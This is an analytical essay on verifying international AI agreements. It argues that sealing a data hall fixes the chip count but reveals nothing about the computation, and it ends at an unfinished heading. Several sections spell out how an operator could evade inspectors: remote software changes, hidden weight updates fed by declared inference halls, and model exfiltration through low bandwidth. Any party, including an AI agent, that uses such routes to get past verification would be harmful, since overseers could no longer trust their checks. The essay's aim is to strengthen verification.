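# Why sealing a compute facility does not constrain the computation inside it

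## What a facility seal is and what an AI data hall does

A facility seal is a set of physical measures that shows whether anyone has added, removed or altered equipment in a building since the last inspection. It starts with a count of the building's contents and combines tamper-evident closures, cameras, guards and controlled entrances. Nuclear inspectors have long relied on such measures. In 2021, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors verified about 27,900 seals on nuclear material and critical equipment.

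Researchers have proposed similar measures for the data centres that develop and run artificial intelligence, with computer chips in place of uranium. The proposals anticipate agreements between governments to limit how AI is developed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to hold back unless they can check that others are doing the same, because holding back alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Hardware is an obvious place to start checking because, as independent scientists explain in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, large-scale AI development needs a great deal of physical equipment that outsiders can detect and measure, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. However, a seal guards the hardware, not the computation that the agreements would limit.

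### The hall and its chips

A data hall is a room or building full of computers that run around the clock. In an AI data hall, most of the work happens on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known, and Google's TPUs do the same job. Several accelerators, often eight, share a server with ordinary processors, memory and storage. The servers sit in racks, tall metal cabinets that stand in rows.

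This equipment needs electricity and cooling on an industrial scale. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model that researchers use as a unit of computing power, can draw about ten kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. A hall with 10,000 H100s therefore needs more than ten megawatts for its servers, plus fans, chillers or liquid pipes to remove the heat. Anyone sealing the hall has to account for every pipe, cable duct and service door, because each is an opening in the wall.

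The chips exchange data over a very fast internal network. Inside a server, and in newer designs inside a whole rack, a chip can pass hundreds of gigabytes a second to its neighbours. Between servers the rate drops to tens of gigabytes a second per chip. The hall's link to the outside world is shared by all the chips and provides much less per chip. The speed of the internal network is a large part of what separates data-centre accelerators from consumer hardware, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes them from gaming cards by the bandwidth between chips.

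### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a long sequence of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is computation that creates a model or changes its weights. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the network, compare its predictions with the correct answers, and work out what small change to each weight would reduce the error. Engineers call this list of changes the gradient. The chips then adjust the weights and start on the next batch. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the prediction is the next word or word fragment. A large run repeats the step thousands or millions of times.

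The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If it sustains 40% of that, one chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 79 years, to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips would finish in about 29 days. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time.

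Dividing the work this way requires a fast network. Each chip handles some of the examples or part of the model, and the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin. If they wait for each other too long, adding chips no longer helps. Shavit describes runs that use hundreds or thousands of linked accelerators for weeks or months, and Baker and colleagues reserve the phrase "large-scale AI compute use" for the use of thousands of AI chips over multiple months. Developers have evidently used faster chips for bigger runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the computing used to train frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the level of today's most advanced ones, doubled roughly every six months over a decade.

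Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. A language model generates its answer one fragment at a time, with a pass through the network for each. Since separate conversations do not depend on each other, distant groups of chips can serve them with little traffic between the groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips that have fast links to each other and a very slow link outward. The slow link would be enough for the text that inference produces but not for the gradients of a distributed training run. Inference can still use as many chips as a large training run, because a popular service answers many people at once.

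In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model tries a task, such as writing a computer program, and an automatic test or another model grades the result. The chips then change the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and changing the weights is training, so a single reinforcement-learning run contains both. Developers typically use reinforcement learning after pre-training, a first phase in which the model learns from large amounts of text. Any agreement that sets a limit in FLOP would have to state whether the computation used to produce the attempts counts towards it.

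### From a count to continuity of knowledge

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as currently deployable but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A seal on a hall is meant to cover the time between inspectors' visits.

*Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of Sandia National Laboratories teaching slides on nuclear safeguards, includes a classroom exercise in which the class chooses an item and puts it in a box, and the instructor takes the box home overnight. The students have to find methods that would reveal any attempt to remove, replace or alter the item while it is away. This is difficult because the person they are guarding against has the box. The operator of a data hall has similar control, since it holds the building and the keys and employs the staff.

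The first step is to establish which chips are in the facility. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could do this to enforce American export controls. Before the visit, the operator supplies a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping records. On site, the inspectors compare the totals with the quantities on record, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, and check the inventory of each rack. The method works only if the record of which chips should be there is trustworthy and the labels are on real chips. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges that they staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone illegally to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors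 should test that the machines work and check the stickers for tampering. A stronger but slower check would be to have a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a seal as a tamper-indicating fastening that joins the movable parts of an enclosure, so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the enclosure. A facility seal in the wider sense includes many of these fastenings. The IAEA's metal seal holds the two ends of a wire loop inside a small body, and technicians identify it by the random scratches on its inner surface, which a forger would have to reproduce. Other seals run light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time of each opening. Sandia National Laboratories stresses that the enclosure deserves as much attention as the fastening, since an intact seal on a door means little if someone can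 cut through the wall beside it.

Cameras monitor whatever the closures cannot hold shut. According to Sandia's slides, the interval between pictures must be shorter than the quickest possible removal, and any movement should appear in two images, to show which way the item went. Avellar and Grunewald would place every camera within view of another, so that tampering with either would be recorded. They also suggest using a laser curtain, a nuclear verification technique in which scanners and cameras monitor a virtual perimeter around the guarded items.

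When the inspector returns, she examines the closures and reviews the recordings. If both are in order, she concludes that the equipment is the same as at her last visit and relies on the earlier count instead of repeating it. Safeguards inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. According to the IAEA, one of its uses is to confirm that an inventory already verified has not changed, which reduces the need to measure it again. The conclusion depends on the accuracy of the first count. If the operator had slipped replicas past the inspectors on the first day, the error would remain even with a perfect seal.

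A data hall is also harder to seal than a store of nuclear material. According to Sandia's slides, camera surveillance works best in storage areas where operators do little that could look like a removal, but technicians in a data hall regularly replace failed parts. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre that found a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips would need 45 replacements a year, or one every eight days, not counting failed cables, power supplies and network switches. The sealing arrangement must therefore allow supervised openings, with a record of each part that enters or leaves. Seals and cameras will also raise false alarms. The IAEA cautions that an anomaly in either does not necessarily mean that material is gone. It settles such cases by verifying the material itself, which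 in a data hall would mean recounting the chips.

### One state inspects another

Two rival states could agree to limit the training of AI models and let each other inspect their data halls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement along these lines, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover runs the size of ones that developers have already completed. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement is only a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that the political will for it did not exist at the time of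 writing.

The prover is the state whose hall is under inspection. It operates the hardware and wants to show that it follows the rules. The verifier is the state that sends inspectors to check the prover's claims. Shavit also uses these terms for a government that oversees companies on its own territory. Verification is harder between rival states, because the prover may have an intelligence service and has good reason to keep its models, code and data from the inspectors. Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random, and in return gained certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

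Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, one that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. Aumann and Lindell introduced this idea to cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), as a middle case between a party that follows the protocol but may try to learn more than it should and a party that will do anything. They thought it fairly described many business, political and diplomatic settings, where people are willing to cheat but not to risk the embarrassment of being caught. Their definition includes a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a cheating strategy succeeds with probability *p*, the honest parties detect the cheating with probability at least ε times *p*. With ε at one half, a strategy with an 80% chance of success has at least a 40% chance of being detected. Whether that is enough to deter a cheater depends on what it stands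 to gain and lose.

The assumption does not cover a state that expels the inspectors and trains whatever models it likes. No seal could stop that, although everyone would know about it. For a state that wants to appear compliant, breaking the seal is one of the worst ways to cheat because the damage is evidence. Such a state would first look for a violation that doesn't require adding or removing chips or opening a sealed door.

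An inspector returns to a hall of 10,000 accelerators that she counted six months earlier. The closures are whole, the recordings are complete, and the log of replaced parts matches the parts. She can be confident that these are the same chips, and from their number she can work out the most computing they could have done. The chips have been running day and night since her last visit, and she cannot tell from the intact seal what they computed or whether the other state has kept to the limit on training.

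## What an intact seal proves

How much an intact seal proves depends on how likely it would be to look intact if the operator had cheated. Suppose the seals and cameras would expose nine in ten attempts to bring in extra chips secretly, and before her visit the inspector puts the chance of such an attempt at 10%. Among 100 halls like this one, ten operators would cheat and nine would be caught, leaving one undetected cheat among 91 halls with clean records. A clean record therefore lowers her estimate from 10% to about 1%. If the seals and cameras caught only half of the attempts, there would be five undetected cheats among 95 clean records, and her estimate would fall only to about 5%.

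The seals and recordings look the same whether the chips trained a prohibited model or answered customers' questions. An inspector who put the chance of a banned training run at 10% before the visit should therefore still put it at 10% afterwards, unless the hall is too small to have completed the run.

### What stays fixed in a sealed hall

If the same chips are present, nobody has removed, added or swapped any. Removed chips could be running in a hidden hall, which is the main concern of Scher and Thiergart. In their proposal, inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras chiefly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Added chips would let the hall compute more than inspectors would expect from the count. A swap could do the same without changing the total, because a newer chip may perform several times as many operations per second as the one it replaces. To notice a swap,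 inspectors need a record of models and serial numbers as well as a total.

The seal gives no information about chips outside the hall. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as two separate violations. A sealed hall helps with the second only indirectly, by preventing the chips inside it from being used elsewhere. A state may own other chips that nobody has counted. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might be unable to locate. A monitoring system cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on those chips. Shavit would therefore monitor the supply chain, so that a state could not acquire chips secretly and understate its total. Scher and Thiergart also expect tracking chips to work better than searching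 for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow.

### The ceiling on computation

The number and type of chips limit how much a hall can compute:

maximum FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in real work. It falls short of 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The seal fixes the first two quantities, and the verifier can get the time from the calendar. The verifier has to assume a utilisation, because the seal does not show how heavily the chips were used.

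Take a hall of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and assume 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They reach 10^25 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, and 10^26 after about 29 days. The same calculation for smaller halls gives very different times:

| Chips in the hall | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
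|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The hall under inspection has 10,000 chips, and the inspector last visited six months ago. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed 6.3 × 10^25 operations since then. She can rule out a run of 10^26 operations but not one of 10^25. The draft agreement between the United States and China bans runs of 10^24 operations or more, which this hall could reach in three days.

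Even the first of those conclusions depends on the 40% figure. If the chips had somehow run at full speed the whole time, the total would be 1.6 × 10^26, and she could no longer rule out the larger run. A cautious verifier would assume 100%, which gives a true upper limit but divides every time in the table by 2.5. An agreement would also have to state which number format its limit refers to, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

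Turned round, the formula gives the largest hall that needs no further checks:

chips = FLOP limit ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × time)

At 40% utilisation, about 7,900 chips would reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP in one year, 790 would reach 10^25, and 79 would reach 10^24. This helps to explain why the draft agreement would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22, the level at which the draft starts to require approval.

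The time in the formula should run from the start of the agreement rather than from the last inspection, because an operator can save a half-trained model and continue later, so a run may span several inspections. A hall of 1,000 chips can perform only 6.3 × 10^24 operations in six months, well below a limit of 10^26, but it could reach that limit after eight years under seal. Few developers would wait that long for a model that would probably be out of date before it was finished, so for halls of this size the count alone is a reasonable safeguard against the largest runs.

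That safeguard weakens if several halls can work on the same model, because they can combine their computing power. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site. One such hall would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while 20 would need 29 days if the slow links between sites didn't reduce efficiency. In practice the links would reduce it somewhat, but a state that wants to hide a run has a reason to accept the loss. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. The formula should then use the total across all the halls that could cooperate, including any the verifier has not found.

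Better algorithms also weaken this protection. They reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability, while the number a hall can perform stays the same. Suppose the number needed halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25, and the hall of 1,000 chips could train it in one year instead of eight. To keep the same protection, the verifiers would have to lower the limit, and with it the size of hall they leave unchecked.

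### A hall without power

A seal does stop computation when it keeps a hall's power disconnected. Without electricity, the hall's utilisation and its ceiling on computation are both zero, however many chips it contains. The operator would disconnect the hall at its transformers or main switches, and inspectors would seal the switches open, along with the connections for backup generators and batteries. If those seals are intact at the next visit, nobody has reconnected the supply and the chips have stood idle.

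A disconnected hall is also simple to check. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reveal what kind of work chips are doing if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise it. But to check that a hall is disconnected, inspectors only have to find out whether it is drawing any power. A full hall's power draw would show on a meter on the supply line, and its heat would show on a thermal camera outside.

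A small part of the hall would be easier to run in secret. The 79 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year fit into ten servers and draw about 100 kilowatts, which a single trailer-mounted generator can supply. The inspectors would therefore have to make sure that no other cable enters the hall. The lights and the inspectors' cameras could run on a separate circuit limited to a few kilowatts, which is too little to run even one eight-chip server at full load.

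Disconnection is easy to reverse. A hall with 100,000 chips could pass 10^25 FLOP about three days after a restart, long before a six-monthly inspection. The seals on the switches would have to send an alarm as soon as anyone opened them, and the other state would need to have decided in advance how to respond. Even then, the alarm may not leave enough time to prevent a violation.

Powering down whole halls denies the operator all use of the hardware in them, including uses the agreement allows, while the chips lose value as newer models appear. It therefore suits a general halt to AI development, or chips that a state has agreed to hold in reserve. If the agreement permits ordinary services, the operator could disconnect only some of the racks. With 9,000 of the inspector's 10,000 chips disconnected, the remaining 1,000 would need 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with 29 days for all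 10,000. Another option is to alter the hardware so that it can serve users but cannot train models.

### Rules about where chips are

Existing and proposed export rules produce the same kind of evidence as a seal, though it is usually less precise. The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the requirement by routing chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to expose such diversions. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips, within a year of enactment, to have a security mechanism that can be used to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

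According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), mechanisms that would satisfy the bill include inspections of the facility, sworn statements by companies, and signals in which a chip reports its position when it connects. One way to check such a signal is to time the chip's replies to servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That may be enough to show that a chip sold to Brazil is not in China, but it cannot show which hall the chip is in. Scher and Thiergart add that anyone who extracted the secret key with which the chip signs its replies could fake its location.

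Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill describes on-site audits only as "periodic". If the operator knows the date, it can remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. A facility seal would leave evidence of the removal. The bill would also let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would give treaty inspectors a figure to compare with the operator's own list on the first day.

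In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Act would reveal where a diverted chip was but could not disable it. Foster's next proposal would go further and require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects.

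The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering location trackers, and quoted an advocate of the measures who put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip bills passing at up to 65%.

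Malaysia plans a different kind of disclosure. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to report their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Import figures would help establish the number of chips in the formula. Power figures could lower the assumed utilisation, since chips that draw little electricity cannot have been used heavily.

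A chip can also be exactly where its licence requires and still be used by someone the export controls are meant to exclude. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, had earlier advised that they did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. An inventory of data centres in those countries could have accounted for every chip without revealing the Chinese customers.

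BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. By the formula above, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days and 10^25 in a little over a year. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the chips between connected sites.

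The rule also requires a licence if a data centre begins to supply more than the threshold to such companies after its chips have arrived, even though no chip has moved. Evidence of this has to come from business records. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. It adds that if the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of the prohibited use. The rule also abolishes the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which let approved data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

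Parts of the rule may still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served the restricted companies have until mid-February to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. The bill has not become law.

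BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) caps each covered chip's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. That screening depends on the recipient's diligence, which a count of the chips would not reveal.

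The November rule also has one exception that depends on what the chips compute. Data centres need no licence for capacity they use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, if the responsible party files an online report. If an operator later used those chips to train a language model, the report would be false, but an inventory of the hall would still list the same chips in the same racks.

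## Why the same sealed hardware can run permitted or prohibited work

Switching chips from a recommender system to language-model training requires new software but no new equipment, and the same is true of most other changes of use in an AI data hall. An accelerator runs whatever program its operator loads, and training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek makes such a switch every day. According to *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the cloud company Atlas Cloud's copy of DeepSeek's own account of its service, all the servers answer users during the busy daytime hours. At night, when demand falls, DeepSeek assigns some of them to research and training. If inspectors had sealed the building, DeepSeek could make these switches for a year without breaking a seal.

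### The argument

Because the chips are programmable, the same machines can run a permitted computation or a prohibited one. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. A seal shows only physical interference, such as someone opening a cabinet or removing a server. An operator can load a different program remotely, which changes the contents of memory and drives without disturbing the seal.

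Sometimes permitted and prohibited work even use the same code and data. Under the draft agreement between the United States and China, inspectors could approve a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, while one of 1.1 × 10^24 would be illegal. The two runs could differ only in the step at which training stops. On the inspector's 10,000 chips, at 40% utilisation, the legal run would take about 62 hours and the illegal one about 76.

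Inspectors learn more from a seal on a drum of highly enriched uranium than from one on a compute facility, because the drum holds the dangerous material itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on recording data-centre traffic, points out that computing power has a much wider range of harmless uses than fissile material. A compute facility is more like an enrichment plant, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" between locating a data centre and determining how its operator uses it.

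### The seal as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why an intact seal leaves the inspector's 10% suspicion of banned training where it was. The rule is simplest when written in odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of an intact seal if there was banned training ÷ chance of an intact seal if there was none)

An inspector who thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator is doing banned training may then find the seals intact. If the operator can do that training without touching a sealed part, intact seals are equally likely whether or not the training took place, so her estimate should stay at 10%.

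Even if seals sometimes break by accident, an intact seal does not change the odds that a hall was used to train a banned model. Suppose that operators have trained a banned model in 100 of 1,000 sealed halls, and that wear or accidents damage the seals in 2% of halls in each group. Inspectors then find intact seals in 98 of the 100 halls used for the banned training and 882 of the other 900. Those 98 halls are still 10% of the 980 with intact seals. More durable seals or more frequent visits would not change this proportion, because seals are equally likely to be intact in both groups.

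The fraction drops below 1 only if some violators have to disturb a sealed part. Suppose the inspectors had installed slow network cables and sealed the cabinets around them, and half of all violators needed to fit faster cables. If the seals exposed all of those violators, 50 guilty halls would remain among the 950 with intact seals, and the inspectors' estimate would fall to about 5%. The estimate improves because the inspectors sealed a part that the banned computation depends on.

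An operator's willingness to accept a seal is also weak evidence of good faith. It would be stronger evidence if violators were more likely to refuse, but an operator that plans to break the rule with software alone loses nothing by agreeing.

### Guards and insiders

Guards on site could miss the start of a banned training run, even a large one. They see who comes in, which cabinets the technicians open, and what is taken out, but none of this has to change when the run begins. The chips were already working day and night, and a guard walking past the racks cannot see which program they are running.

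The engineers who write the code and prepare the data know what they are training. Baker and colleagues therefore treat whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies as separate layers of verification. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are relatively simple and have precedents. How well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs, how loyal those accomplices are and how well they can lie.

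If 20 people have to know about a banned run and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. If nobody reports anything, the inspector's estimate of the probability of a banned run falls from 10% to about 4%. If only five people know, the chance of a report is 23%, and silence lowers her estimate to about 8%. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because a government hiding a run would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families. Even so, silence from insiders is evidence about the computation, which an intact seal is not, and inspectors could gather that evidence in an unsealed hall.

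### A hall with no outside connection

A seal on the hardware does not stop data from entering or leaving the hall. A hall that serves customers has to receive their questions and send back answers, and the operator can use the same connection to bring in the code for a banned run and take out the finished model. Neither would be possible if nothing could enter or leave the hall.

Limiting the connection to what customers need would still leave enough bandwidth to send out a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay whose author had studied the question for about a week, estimates that a server rack with the power of 100 H100s takes in about 20 kilobytes of text a second when it serves today's language models. It puts the lowest limit that would not disrupt the service at about 100 kilobytes a second per rack. At that limit, the inspector's hall, with about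 100 such racks, could send out 10 megabytes a second. Sending out a model with 100 billion one-byte weights would take under three hours, or about 12 days if the operator had to hide it in 1% of the traffic.

Cutting the connection altogether would be stronger, but the operator could have loaded everything it needed beforehand. Training code takes up a few megabytes. Fifteen trillion word fragments of training text, at about four bytes each, take up some 60 terabytes, which fits on the drives of one or two servers. More data could arrive later on replacement drives, since a full drive looks the same as an empty one. The finished model wouldn't have to leave the hall. Training it already breaks the rule, and the operator could use it there or keep it until the agreement ended.

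The objection holds for a hall where inspectors examine all data and storage devices on the way in and out. Such isolation can help verification. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre, so that verifiers can monitor every copy in one place. But isolation requires control over data, which is harder to inspect than equipment, and a hall with no outside connection could not serve the public.

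### Training that consists largely of inference

Inspectors may be able to recognize pre-training without access to the code, because it looks different from inference from the outside. Thousands of chips exchange gradients at every step for weeks, while a chat service generates little traffic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software that sorts computing jobs by their activity can identify training in cooperative clouds, where customers have no reason to disguise it. But nobody has systematically tested such software against deliberate evasion, and power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

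Reinforcement learning blurs the difference between inference and training even when nobody is trying to hide anything, because it alternates between the two. The model produces attempts at a task, called rollouts, through inference, and the developer then updates the weights. After each update, the developer copies the new weights to the inference servers, which generate the next batch. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that developers generate rollouts with the same inference software they use to serve customers. They have to keep generating new rollouts because the model changes with every update.

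Several teams have measured this generation's share of the work. *SRT* (2026) puts it at 65% of training time on average across four algorithms, using a small model of 1.5 billion weights. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take up 70% of the computing resources when a rollout may run to 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The share depends heavily on the length of the rollouts, as *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows for two Cantonese-language models. In a short first stage, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the second stage, the models wrote much longer reasoning, and the shares rose to 81% for the smaller model and 87% for the larger, or 770 of the 889 seconds in a typical training step.

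Generating rollouts and training on them do not have to happen in the same building. According to *ReFlow* (2026), recent systems increasingly do the two in parallel on separate hardware, and the model trains on rollouts from a slightly older version of itself. An inspector could then visit a hall where every chip is running inference, all of it for a training run elsewhere.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a state could exploit this. Its declared halls, with 95% of its chips, would generate rollouts, and a hidden 5% would update the model. The hidden chips could not learn from all the rollouts, but the essay cites research suggesting that the most informative few per cent are enough. The state would then have to send the new weights back to the declared halls. At 100 kilobytes a second, a small specialised model of three gigabytes would take about eight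 hours to reach a rack. Developers normally update the weights every few minutes, but the author thinks that waiting hours between updates would do little harm. Nobody has demonstrated the whole scheme, and the 5% figure is a guess based on how accurately intelligence agencies have counted other countries' weapons.

The blurring also affects how an agreement should measure a run. According to SortedRL, generation is slow mainly because the chips wait for data from memory, so its share of chip time is larger than its share of the arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, learning from a piece of text takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the developer trains once on every rollout, generation accounts for about a quarter of the FLOP, even where it takes four-fifths of the time. If the developer discards 19 rollouts out of 20, generation accounts for about 87% of the FLOP.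 The same runs would therefore rank differently under a limit in FLOP than under a limit in chip-hours.

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. On a natural reading this includes the rollouts, although the definition does not mention them separately. The draft also sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. The inspector's hall could reach that limit in seven hours if all its chips ran at 40% of their peak arithmetic speed.

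### What each rule requires the verifier to know

How much the seal leaves open depends on what the agreement prohibits. The table lists five possible rules for a hall with an intact seal and a verified chip count.

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | What the seal contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | No chip is computing anything | Sufficient evidence, if the seals hold the power switches open |
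| Cap on training compute | How many operations each run used, over all its sessions and sites | An upper limit, which is enough only for small halls |
| Ban on training | No chip changed a model's weights or generated rollouts for training elsewhere | Assurance that no chips have left the hall |
| Approved models only | Which model the chips ran each time | The same assurance |
| No banned uses | What users asked for and what the model produced | The same assurance |

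To check the cap on compute, the verifier needs one number for each run, but has to know which sessions belong to the same run. To check a ban on training, the verifier also needs to know the purpose of the inference, because rollouts are inference done for training. Compute totals are almost irrelevant to the last two rules. A chat service and a fraud operation could use the same approved model for the same number of hours, and only the text would show the difference. That text includes customers' private conversations, so the stricter the rule on use, the more the operator has to protect from the inspectors.

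Agreements could also combine conditions. In Shavit's example, a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning in writing code would have to stay below a set score on a chosen test. To check this, the verifier would need to know how the developer trained the model and to test the model itself. Baker and colleagues find that the main difficulty in checking most such rules is identifying the models, data and code that the operator used. Once the verifier has that information, it can run whatever test the rule requires.

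### Whether totals are enough

Researchers disagree about how detailed this information has to be. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya expects that knowing the total FLOP that went into a model and how a hall's work divides between training and inference will not be enough to stop covert development or use of AI. According to the draft, governments might plausibly want to require developers to report their models during and after training, use only approved models, and refuse uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. A hall could accurately report that 100% of its work is inference and still be breaking all of these rules.

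Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (each time data goes through a model) and the hardware that performed it. The hardest violation to catch would be using an approved model for a banned purpose. According to the draft, a system that could detect this by re-running recorded work would also detect unapproved models and secret training. Such a system would be much larger and more intrusive, and Cankaya asks readers whether it attempts too much.

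For a narrower goal, verifiers may need only total chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart want to show that nobody has used a known group of chips for a large training run. If the operator can account for most of the chip-hours, and the remainder is too small for such a run, the verifier doesn't need to know what each customer asked. The essay on slowing training similarly argues that if verifiers could trace more than 95% of a hall's computation to the approved model, an operator would gain little from secretly generating rollouts on the rest, because its hidden chips might provide about as much capacity.

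These positions partly concern different rules. The case for totals is good for a compute cap but weaker for a ban on training, because a simple split between training and inference would count rollouts as permitted inference. The essay's 95% figure avoids this mistake because it covers only inference by the declared model, and a model in the middle of reinforcement learning is a different one. But to establish that figure, verifiers would have to re-run a sample of individual answers and compare the results. The total would then depend on the kind of detailed evidence Cankaya calls for, although verifiers could collect less of it and would not have to judge what the answers were for.

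### How the MIRI draft combines location and use

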